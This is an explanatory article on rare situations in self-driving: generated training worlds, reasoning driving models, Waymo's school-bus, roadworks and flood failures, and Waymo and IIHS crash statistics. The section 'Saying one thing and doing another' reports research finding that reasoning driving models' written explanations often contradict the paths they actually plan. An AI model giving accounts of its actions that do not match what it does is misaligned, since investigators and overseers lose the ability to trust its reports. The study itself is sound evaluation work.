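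Generated scenes contain errors. An automatic judge rated objects in M4World's videos as matching their reference pictures 63 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for objects in real videos. A person watching a video would not notice if the lidar data put a truck at the wrong distance, but a detector could learn from the error. The researchers found that a standard technique for making a generator follow its instructions systematically shifted the lidar distances, so they replaced it.

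The team has not yet let a driving system steer through the generated world. One obstacle is that M4World is slow. On eight high-end processors, it produced 2.3 frames per second for six cameras and a lidar at medium resolution, while the cars that supplied its training data recorded ten.

### Waymo's generated streets

Waymo (2026) announced its own world model in February. It produces camera images and lidar data in the form Waymo's sensors would record. The published examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge, a tornado, and a flooded suburban cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

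Waymo built the model on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. It then trained the model further to convert that knowledge into lidar data. The general training is the main advantage, because a fleet that has never encountered a tornado has no recording of one to modify. According to The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo says this training lets it explore situations its cars have never directly observed.

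Waymo gave no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the announcement, as The Decoder points out. The examples show that the model can produce convincing pictures of rare scenes, but not whether its flood water would reflect a laser beam as real water does, or whether practising in the generated scenes makes the cars safer. Cheng and colleagues ran a narrower experiment, but they measured performance on the task that their generated clips were meant to improve.

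Engineers using world models must also decide which situations to generate. They will easily think of a tornado, but they are less likely to think of people in yellow clothing or a leash stretched across a gap, which a taxi is far more likely to encounter.

### The argument for common sense

Searching and simulation both work best on a situation that a person or a program has already identified. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued since at least 2016 that this is not enough, because nobody can list everything that might happen on a road. *Face It, Self-Driving Cars Still Haven’t Earned Their Stripes* (2023) reprints a 2016 interview in which he gives the example of a parade. A driver who has rarely seen a parade still understands that many people are around and that it would be wise to stop and wait, but a network that has learned to detect individual pedestrians may fail to interpret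 the crowd.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell makes a similar case in an essay republished by The Next Web as *Snowmen can’t walk — but your Tesla thinks they can* (2021). A human driver will steer round broken glass but carry on towards a flock of pigeons, knowing that the birds will fly away. If a ball bounces into the road, the driver expects a child to run after it. Mitchell doubts that more training data or explicit rules will give a car this ability, because it depends on broad knowledge of objects, animals and people that humans start learning as babies.

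An earlier workshop report, *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020), gives the argument in more technical terms. It contrasts interpolation, which fills gaps between familiar examples, with extrapolation to situations of a different kind. Machine learning mostly interpolates, whereas people can also extrapolate using abstract ideas and analogies. The report adds that researchers disagreed about whether more data or larger networks would solve the problem.

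Large language models have since weakened part of this argument. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun et al., 2026) uses the ball and the child as an example of what a driving system could infer with such a model. In an interview that does not deal with cars, Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), Mitchell says she "never would've dreamed" that training on huge amounts of human text and images could take AI this far. She also finds it hard to say what counts as out-of-distribution for a model trained on nearly everything.

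So more data did produce much of what Marcus and Mitchell thought was missing, though the data came mainly from books and websites rather than roads. Their argument still applies in a narrower form. A model may infer that a child could follow the ball, but this helps only if it makes the car brake in time.

### Models that write before they steer

Several recent driving models are meant to make that connection. These reasoning models take in camera images, write a few sentences about the scene and the planned maneuver, and then produce a path for the next few seconds. Nvidia's Alpamayo models are the best-known examples.

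In *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models on KITScenes LongTail, a set of 1,000 nine-second scenes they recorded in south-west Germany over two years. The scenes include road closures, accidents, roadworks, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at over 100 km/h. Each model received an instruction, such as to overtake a particular truck, and had to plan the next five seconds. None of the models had trained on these scenes.

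The score compares the planned path with several reference paths. A path close to the expert driver's gets 10 points. The right manoeuvre at the wrong speed gets 7, and a reasonable path that ignores the instruction gets 4. Leaving the road gets 1, and a crash gets 0. For the first three kinds of path, the program deducts up to two points for jerky or winding driving and reduces the score if the match is only partial. A path that matches none of the references usually gets 3.5. This is fairer than measuring the distance from a single human path, because a car gets credit for doing something different but reasonable.

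The table gives the average score for two conventional planners and four reasoning models. The last two columns are from further experiments on the reasoning models.

| Model | Score | Score without its reasoning | Score when a program carries out its stated actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD (conventional) | 3.29 | – | – |
| DMAD (conventional) | 3.52 | – | – |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 | 3.30 | 3.90 |
| OneVL | 3.91 | 3.85 | 4.42 |
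| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 | 5.10 | 4.69 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude from the first column that reasoning models generalise better to rare scenes. Alpamayo clearly outscored both conventional planners, but AutoVLA, which also reasons in words, scored lower than they did. The models also differ in design and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The best average is only halfway up the scale. Alpamayo's lead disappears when the models are compared by median score, which was 3.5 for both Alpamayo models and both conventional planners.

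General-purpose models give Marcus and Mitchell's critics some better evidence. Given a single front-camera image, the car's past path and the instruction, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 4.18 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored 4.05. Neither model was built specifically to drive, but both did better than the two conventional planners. However, a safe path that ignores the instruction would also score about 4, so these scores may reflect sensible caution more than an understanding of the scene.

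### Saying one thing and doing another

A model's written reasoning often doesn't match its driving. A model might write that the right side of its lane is closed and that it will slow down and steer left, then plan a path straight ahead at the same speed.

Wagner and colleagues measured this with a program that extracts four actions from the model's text and compares them with the planned path. The actions are the steering and the change of speed, each for the first three seconds and for the last two. Across ten models, at least one action did not match the path in 50 to 97 per cent of scenes, depending on the model. The path from Alpamayo 2, the best planner, matched its text on all four actions in only 14 per cent of scenes.

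Requiring all four actions to match is a strict test, but Alpamayo 2 matched 56 per cent of the individual actions, which is still poor for text meant to describe what the car is about to do. The researchers checked that their program could recognise the same action in different wordings, so misreading probably doesn't explain most of the mismatch.

The researchers next removed the reasoning, either by hiding it from the part of the model that plans the path or by stopping the model from writing it. Scores hardly changed, and three of the four models did slightly better. When they made the Alpamayo models write nonsense, the planned paths got only moderately worse. The planner apparently gets most of its information directly from the images, so the written text can't be the main reason for Alpamayo's good scores.

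Eight of the ten models scored higher when the researchers had a simple program carry out the actions each model had described in text, instead of using the path the model had planned. A model that plans poorly may therefore understand the scene well enough but fail to turn its decision into a path. Wagner and colleagues suggest letting language models choose the action and leaving conventional control software to carry it out.

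That advice doesn't suit the strongest models. Both Alpamayo models scored lower when the program followed their stated actions than when it followed their paths. An investigator who read Alpamayo's text after a crash might therefore learn little about why the car acted as it did.

Other road users did not react to the planned path in any of these tests. In a separate simulated comparison, the score had a correlation of 0.59 with results from closed-loop driving. It predicts those results better than distance from the expert's path does, but only roughly.

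### Reasoning as a training signal

Written reasoning may be more useful in training than on the road. Huang and colleagues used their 20,000 rare clips to test this with a driving model called nuVLA. They trained several versions with the same design on the same clips, but with different kinds of written annotation. Spatial annotations describe where things are and how they are moving. Decision annotations record what the driver did and why, and counterfactual annotations indicate whether another action would have been safe.

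The researchers scored each five-second plan out of 100 with this formula:

score = C × D × (0.3P + 0.2K + 0.5H)

C scores avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault, and D scores staying on the drivable part of the road. P measures progress along the route, K measures comfort, and H measures similarity to the path that was actually driven. C and D multiply the other terms, so a smooth, humanlike plan scores badly if it causes a collision.

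The version trained only to plan paths scored 64.98, and the version trained with all three kinds of annotation scored 73.09. The collision component rose from 94.87 to 96.25 and the road component from 92.10 to 96.25. Because the model wrote no reasoning while planning, the benefit came entirely from what it had learned in training. This is better evidence that reasoning helps than the KITScenes comparison, because these two versions differed only in their annotations.

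It also supports a different conclusion from Marcus's. The model had more to learn from each rare clip because the annotations identified what mattered in the scene as well as where the car went. It did not work out an unfamiliar scene from general principles as it drove. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted the explanations using the recorded future path, and people corrected them, so they fit what the driver did but may partly be hindsight and do not record what the driver was thinking.

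In the same project, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose model without driving-specific training, correctly answered 69 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the geometry of a scene, but its coordinates were accurate enough only 2.4 per cent of the time. Training on the dataset raised that figure from 0.1 to 46.3 per cent for an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. A model may thus identify a parade and determine that the car should wait, yet be unable to locate the start of the parade.

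Alpamayo 1.5 scored 50.45 on these clips, below the conventional planners UniAD (55.65) and DiffusionDrive (57.86), which, unlike Alpamayo, had trained on them. It lost most of its points on similarity to the recorded driver, which carries half the weight inside the brackets. Its collision component was as good as theirs, at about 90, so the result doesn't suggest that Alpamayo is more dangerous. It does show that the ranking of these models depends on the test and on what each has trained on.

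Training on rare scenes also doesn't replace training on ordinary ones. On NAVSIM, an established planning test that does not focus on rare scenes, nuVLA scored 72.73 after training on the rare clips and 81.95 after training on NAVSIM's own data. Differences between the two sets of sensors may explain some of the gap.

Huang and colleagues also built a version that wrote out its reasoning before each plan. It scored 70.23 and took 1.71 seconds per plan, while a comparable version without written reasoning scored 70.91 and took 0.20 seconds. Yu and colleagues say the conflict between slow reasoning and the split-second demands of vehicle control is unresolved.

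How much the delay matters depends on the situation. A car travelling at 50 km/h that detects a closed road 150 metres ahead has more than ten seconds before it gets there. At Williston, the lorry entered the Tesla's lane only two or three seconds before impact, so a delay of 1.71 seconds would have left too little distance to stop, even with hard braking.

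## Driverless taxis: working within limits, and the situations that still go wrong

A taxi company can choose where and when its cars run, so its software does not need to drive anywhere in any weather. Waymo limits the places and conditions in which its cars drive (their operational design domain), maps the streets in detail, and fits overlapping sensors. Its cars stop when the software's confidence is low, and remote staff can advise them. These measures let Waymo run a service before its software can handle every situation. Its cars have still failed repeatedly in familiar situations involving school buses, roadworks and floods.

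### Five ways to make driving easier

Limiting the operational design domain removes the most situations, because it rules out whole kinds of road and weather at once. In Denver, which Waymo opened to the public in September 2026, dozens of cars serve 60 square miles and never have to cross a mountain pass, according to The Colorado Sun (2026). Waymo can also shrink the domain at short notice, as it did on 23 November when it paused its San Francisco Bay Area service because of forecast storms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). But a company can exclude only what it can specify in advance, such as a road, an hour or a forecast. It can't exclude Koopman's kitchen chairs, foot races and stretched leashes this way, because they turn up on ordinary streets inside the domain.

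Maps remove much of the work of interpreting a street. Before opening in a city, Waymo maps the roads, adapts its software to local conditions and sends out cars for months with a person on board to monitor them, according to *Waymo begins fully autonomous testing in Detroit, other northern cities* (2026). The software then doesn't have to work out a junction's layout on every visit, and it can allow for a stop sign hidden behind a parked lorry. It must still interpret anything that has changed since the survey. Roadworks are especially difficult because they change things the map records, such as which lanes are open.

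Overlapping sensors can handle many situations that are hard only because of the light. A white trailer against a bright sky still reflects laser light and radio waves, so a car with lidar can measure it even if the cameras lose its outline. But Uber's car in Tempe also had lidar, and it still failed to predict where Elaine Herzberg would go. A car with good sensors still has to work out what an object will do and which rules apply to it.

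A driverless taxi can handle some situations its engineers didn't anticipate by making a safe stop. If the software can't find an acceptable path, the car stops where it is or pulls over, reaching what engineers call a minimal risk condition. The same response works for a sofa in the road, a parade or a fallen tree. It fails when the software misreads a situation without flagging any uncertainty, or when the car stops somewhere dangerous or in the way of others.

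The last measure is to get help from a person. Waymo has about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 taxis, or one for every 43 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). About half work in the United States and half in the Philippines. They respond to the car's requests for help but don't steer it. Only a US team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped car remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

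Waymo (2026) gives the typical one-way delay as 150 milliseconds to its US centres and 250 to those abroad. That is fast enough for advice, though the agent also needs time to look and reply. Remote agents help most when the software can't interpret a scene that a person can understand at a glance. They can't help if the car never sends a request, and they may answer wrongly or receive too many requests at once.

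### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop sign on a hinged arm, which the driver extends while children get on or off. All 50 states require other drivers to stop for this signal. Waymo's cars encounter school buses often. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying that the company's cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters every week.

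On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and approached the right-hand side of a stopped school bus. The bus had its lights flashing and had extended its stop arm and its crossing arm, a bar that swings out from the front. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and drove away along the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Since Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week, the agency thought it very likely that there had been other such incidents.

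Atlanta's schools had recorded six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses since May, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Texas, the Austin school district, which had cameras on all 519 of its buses, documented 19 such violations between the start of the school year and 20 November. In one, a Waymo car drove past while a student was still crossing the road.

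Waymo explained the cause in a filing that NHTSA published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company had programmed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. On 20 August 2025 it released software that used a new method to predict what other road users intended to do. Because of the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

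Both functions were sensible, and the one for priority vehicles had existed before without causing this behaviour, but they worked badly together. Waymo's cars had passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025, but those miles could not be used to predict how the August software would behave near a school bus. This is the difficulty with updates that Koopman describes, and here it arose where children were crossing the road.

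Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October. On 30 October the company decided to correct it before the next regular software release, and it updated the whole fleet between 5 and 17 November. With the new software, a car no longer prioritises keeping out of the way over waiting for the bus. Peña said the updates had made the cars better than human drivers "in this important area", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). On 10 December Waymo filed a safety recall for 3,067 cars, all of which already had the correction. It knew of no collisions caused by the fault.

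### After the repair

The violations continued, and Austin had counted 20 by 1 December, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). Early that month the district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo tested two of its cars there for four hours. The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, said two or three more violations followed the test, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

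Video of one on 19 December, described in The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (2026), appears to show a Waymo car slowing but not stopping as an adult and a child cross in front of it. Austin's total was 24 by mid-January, and Atlanta's was nine by the end of the month.

The Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. This would have prevented nearly every school-bus encounter in the district, but Waymo would have lost more than eight hours of service a day, including both rush hours, and it refused. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Koopman calls this putting operations ahead of safety. He has a point, since a company that relies on operating limits to make up for gaps in its software should be willing to tighten those limits when it finds a gap.

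A case from 12 January 2026 shows a different fault. An empty Waymo car was heading east on an Austin street with two lanes each way and a turning lane when it stopped for a school bus picking up students on the other side. It was the first vehicle to stop. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus's extended stop arms. This account comes from preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

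Up to that point, two of Waymo's safeguards had worked. The software had detected its uncertainty, and the car had waited. The remote assistant then gave the wrong answer, though the software had nearly reached the right one. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned seven companies about remote assistance and reports that all of them claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice. It says the NTSB case casts doubt on this claim. It is hard to see how the car could have ignored this advice, because it had requested it to find out whether moving was allowed.

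Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo car moved. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, so Waymo's 24 are a tiny share. Judging whether its cars are better than people at this requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encounters. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each of its cars.

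On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the safety recall had worked. The query, numbered RQ26006 (The Machine Record, *NHTSA opened a recall query*, 2026), covers 2,895 vehicles (Reuters, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). NHTSA said it opened the query because most of the reported incidents happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished installing the correction. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

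Most incidents came after Waymo corrected the software, but this may be partly because that period was longer. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the correction, and NHTSA opened its query almost a year after it. Even if the correction had halved the rate of violations, most could still have come afterwards. In Austin, the district documented 19 violations in roughly the first three months of the school year and five in the next eight weeks, which included the winter holiday. The correction probably helped, but it clearly did not solve the problem. The absence of citations since March is encouraging, although violations are cited only if someone records them, and part of that period was the summer holiday.

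### One rule, several faults

The most likely explanation for the later violations is that Waymo had fixed only one of several faults. Atlanta's first case was in May 2025, three months before the release that Waymo blamed. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, while Austin alone had documented 19 violations by 20 November. At least some of the cars must have been passing buses for another reason all along.

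One possible cause is that the perception system sometimes fails to recognise the bus's signals. The question that the car sent on 12 January suggests this, as does Waymo's work with the Austin district to collect data on different light patterns. Lights vary with the make of bus, and their appearance changes with the sun and the viewing angle. If this is the cause, more examples should help. Mistakes by remote agents are another possible cause, but the NTSB has described only one in detail. The planner may also still give some other aim priority over waiting, perhaps only at certain junctions. NHTSA's query is meant to identify the causes, and until it does, none of these can be ruled out.

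Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the Atlanta incident an "edge case". The fleet encounters stopped school buses thousands of times a week, so they are not rare, though particular versions of the situation may be, such as a bus seen from a side street or across five lanes. A person who has learned the rule can immediately apply it to all of these, but Waymo's cars apparently could not, even though the company knew the rule, had the recordings and was under pressure from two federal agencies.

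If no single fix works for every stopped school bus, then "stopped school bus" covers several types of situation, and a list of such names isn't enough to support Mobileye's claim that the long tail can be enumerated. But the school bus failures are weak evidence for a fundamental limit on learning, because an update introduced the best-understood fault, and simulated tests with buses at many angles might have caught it before release.

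### Towed pickups, school zones and cones

The school-bus safety recall was Waymo's fourth in two years, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. The three earlier ones followed collisions with objects. In December 2023 two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup, a few minutes apart, while a tow truck was pulling it backwards and at an angle across two lanes. The software had wrongly predicted where the pickup would go, and in February 2024 Waymo recalled the software on 444 cars. In June 2024 it recalled the software on 672 cars after one hit a wooden pole in a Phoenix alley. The software had rated the pole as unlikely to do much damage, and the map did not mark a hard edge to the roadway. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 cars after collisions with gates and chains across the road.

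Only the pickup was a really unusual sight. It also shows a disadvantage of running the same software across a fleet. Two human drivers might well have judged that odd combination differently, but the second Waymo car made the same mistake as the first. The advantage is that one correction reaches every car.

A network can learn to recognise an object from more examples. Rare rules are harder to learn because the scene may look almost the same whether or not the rule applies. Many American school zones, for example, have a lower speed limit only at certain hours. On 9 October 2026 NHTSA confirmed that it was reviewing allegations that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed these limits. According to AutoSpies, the review covers 2026 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles and began with one complaint to the agency, three reports on social media and three videos from a petitioner. This evidence is weak and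 does not show the cause. A car could speed because it missed the sign, because its map had the wrong hours, or because its software was matching the speed of traffic.

Roadworks combine unfamiliar objects with temporary rules. For example, a row of cones can close a lane that the map and the painted lines show as open. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways (motorways) in November 2025. Its co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said at the time that freeway driving was "very easy to learn but very hard to master".

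The following April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars recognised closures. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 cars, gives two possible reasons: the software failed to recognise the roadworks, or it put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards. The second is much like the school-bus fault, in which a sensible aim overrode a more important one.

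Waymo's first corrections were again not enough. On 5 November 2026 three of its cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, though nobody was hurt. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, saying the incidents had come after an earlier restriction and corrective action by Waymo, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026).

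Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city that had them (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*), though it kept testing on freeways with people behind the wheel. Restricting where its taxis drive let Waymo drop freeways and keep running on city streets. But after a year of service, it had to stop carrying passengers on freeways because of a hazard that any regular freeway driver meets.

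### When stopping is the mistake

A driverless car must either stay where it is or get out of the way when its software is uncertain or the car has just been in a collision. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The taxi braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It should have stayed there, but its software made it pull towards the side of the road with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) and seriously injuring her.

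Pulling over is often the right thing to do after a minor collision. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise to investigate, found that the software had classified this collision as a side impact and had lost track of the woman. The collision was unusual, but the dragging happened because the software applied a routine manoeuvre in the wrong circumstances. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars so that they would stay still after a collision of this kind. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

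Staying still can also cause trouble, especially when many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps*. But the cars sometimes asked a remote agent for confirmation first, and the blackout produced so many requests that a backlog formed. Fortune (2025) reported that some cars stopped in the middle of junctions and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended the service.

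Such an event can quickly overwhelm the agents. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour, the agents receive 50 a minute and have time to spare. But if the lights go out in one city and 800 cars there each start sending a request every two minutes, those cars alone send 400 a minute, and the queue grows by at least 260 a minute. The waiting cars block junctions, which creates more confusing situations and more requests.

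These figures are invented, but they show why a low average rate of requests can be misleading. A small staff can handle rare hazards that arrive one at a time, but a blackout affects every car in a city at once, so the company needs either many spare agents or software that can proceed without them. Crowds can have a similar effect. During San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations in 2026, several Waymo cars sat in traffic until their batteries ran out, according to Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*.

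On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. Its software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going, and the flood swept it into a creek. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars and describes this as a fault on faster roads, where a car might slow for deep water without stopping. The car failed in how it responded to the water, not in detecting it. Waymo had presented simulations of flooded streets two months earlier, so its engineers already knew that its cars could encounter floods.

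Waymo narrowed its operational design domain while its engineers worked on a final correction, changing its maps and weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. But a company can't tell from a citywide forecast which underpass will flood, and on 20 May a Waymo taxi in Atlanta drove through flooded streets several times and left its passenger, a local reporter, stranded. Waymo paused service in six southern cities around that time, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

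In San Francisco that November, the cars stopped for floodwater. One sat in the middle of a flooded pedestrian crossing while other drivers went around it, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Deciding when to stop for water involves the same trade-off as deciding when to brake for gantries. If the software treats too much water as passable, a car may float away, but if it treats too little as passable, the fleet blocks the streets every time it rains hard. Depth is hard to judge from the surface, for people as well as for sensors, although a person can watch whether the car in front gets through.

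Waymo responded by suspending the service for a day, and did so again the following week before the next storms arrived. Keeping taxis off flooded roads is sensible, but it means a city can't count on driverless taxis during storms, when many people would rather not walk.

### Driving in snow

Denver is the first city with substantial snowfall where Waymo carries the public. The city averages about 56 inches (142 cm) of snow a year, against less than five in Nashville, previously the coldest city on Waymo's list, according to The Next Web's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. When the service opened, Waymo did not say whether the cars would drive in snow. On 23 November 2026 it was still testing them in winter conditions, the Los Angeles Times reported, so the service is not yet proven in snow.

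In Detroit, Waymo began testing without a person at the wheel in October 2026, with rides for employees only and no date for opening to the public. Its newer taxi, the Ojai, has sixth-generation sensors and software that the company designed with winter in mind. Waymo's *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) had already listed rain, fog, sandstorms and freezing temperatures among the conditions the company's cars could handle, and presented snow as the next extension. As the San Francisco floods showed, a car that can handle rain may still have trouble on flooded roads.

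Maps help in snow, because a car that knows its position can work out where the lanes are even when it can't see the markings. But drivers on a snowy street often follow existing tyre tracks, which may run between two mapped lanes. Ploughs and snowbanks also change the usable width of the road from one day to the next. A heavy snowfall affects the whole fleet at once, as the blackout did, so remote agents would have the same trouble keeping up.

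In the United States, Waymo largely decides when the snow is too heavy for its taxis. European Union rules make weather limits part of a driverless system's approval and require the car to bring itself to a safe state when it reaches those limits. Waymo hopes to start a service in Munich in late 2027. If its approval there does not cover snow, its taxis will have to stop running when snow falls.

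## What the crash record of driverless cars shows

A crash rate can show whether driverless taxis are more dangerous than human drivers because it accounts for how far the taxis drove without trouble, which a list of failures leaves out. It also reflects hazards that no engineer thought of, in proportion to how often the cars meet them.

Waymo publishes by far the largest record. By the end of June 2026, its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 per cent fewer than the 3.77 it estimates human drivers would have had in the same areas. These figures, published in September, were still the latest in late November.

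The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages and the number of crashes avoided that Waymo reports. The last column shows how far chance alone could move each percentage, at 95 per cent confidence, if the estimate for human drivers is exactly right.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Range from chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
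| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

### How Waymo estimates the human rate

The figures for human drivers start from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then makes three choices that affect the result.

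The human crash rate compared with Waymo's counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has had a crash after 100. Waymo's rate is crashes per mile driven by its cars, so the human rate has to be calculated the same way. American crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead would cut the human rate by almost half.

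Waymo also adjusts the human crash rate for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and two in its suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving in the centre. Their citywide rate is 2.8. If Waymo does 70 per cent of its driving in the centre, the fair comparison is with a human rate of 4.8. The available mileage data don't allow a similar adjustment for time of day.

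The third choice is a correction for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that the police never hear of 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 per million miles and Waymo's would still be 74 per cent lower. The airbag figures have no correction and show the same 82 per cent reduction. The main result therefore doesn't depend on the correction, but Waymo's claim in September that "at least 841 people" had avoided injury does. Without the correction, the number of crashes avoided is nearer 510, so 841 is an estimate and not a minimum.

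Waymo's figures for its own cars come from the crashes it must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) notes that federal records list 797 Waymo crashes in six months, a large number beside the 183 injury crashes in all. Many were very minor. In 41 per cent of the collisions Waymo has reported, the impact changed the speed of the vehicles by less than 1 mph.

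The method has passed peer review in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered the first 56.7 million miles. Waymo also offers its mileage and crash list for download, so anyone can redo the calculation.

### An outside check

Waymo reports its crashes more completely than human drivers do, so it raises the human crash count to make the two comparable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, instead reduced the driverless count to the crashes that human drivers would have reported.

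Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of crashes that driverless-car companies had reported from 2021 to 2024. Removing duplicates and incidents that were not crashes left 736. They then judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police, counting those in which an airbag fired but not those in which someone complained of pain and left the scene. Only 22 per cent met this standard, and 64 of those involved Waymo cars with no driver.

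Waymo had driven about 50 million driverless miles in that time. TechSpot reports a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. Waymo's own figure is almost the same, and this agreement is the best reason to believe the result, although both studies depend on crash reports and mileage that Waymo supplied.

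The results vary more from city to city. IIHS found 76 per cent fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin. The Austin result is probably noise, because Waymo began there only in 2024, on a small scale. If human drivers would have had four crashes over the same distance, one crash more or less changes the result by 25 percentage points. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes there.

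The San Francisco figures are harder to reconcile. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes in the Bay Area, while IIHS found 35 per cent fewer crashes of all kinds. Part of the gap may come from minor bumps, which a careful car can't always avoid. Another part may come from Waymo's weighting by place. Its human benchmark for the Bay Area is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 2.49 in Los Angeles, so the Bay Area accounts for more than half of all the human crashes in the comparison. Without the Bay Area, the overall reduction falls from 82 to about 73 per cent, which is still large.

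### Where the reduction comes from

Junctions account for nearly half of the injury crashes that Waymo's cars avoided. Human drivers would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles there, while Waymo's cars had 15, or 96 per cent fewer. These are mostly collisions with crossing or turning traffic. At the time of the Williston crash, no manufacturer's emergency braking could handle that kind of hazard. This part of the long tail has proved manageable for a car with lidar and software designed for crossing vehicles.

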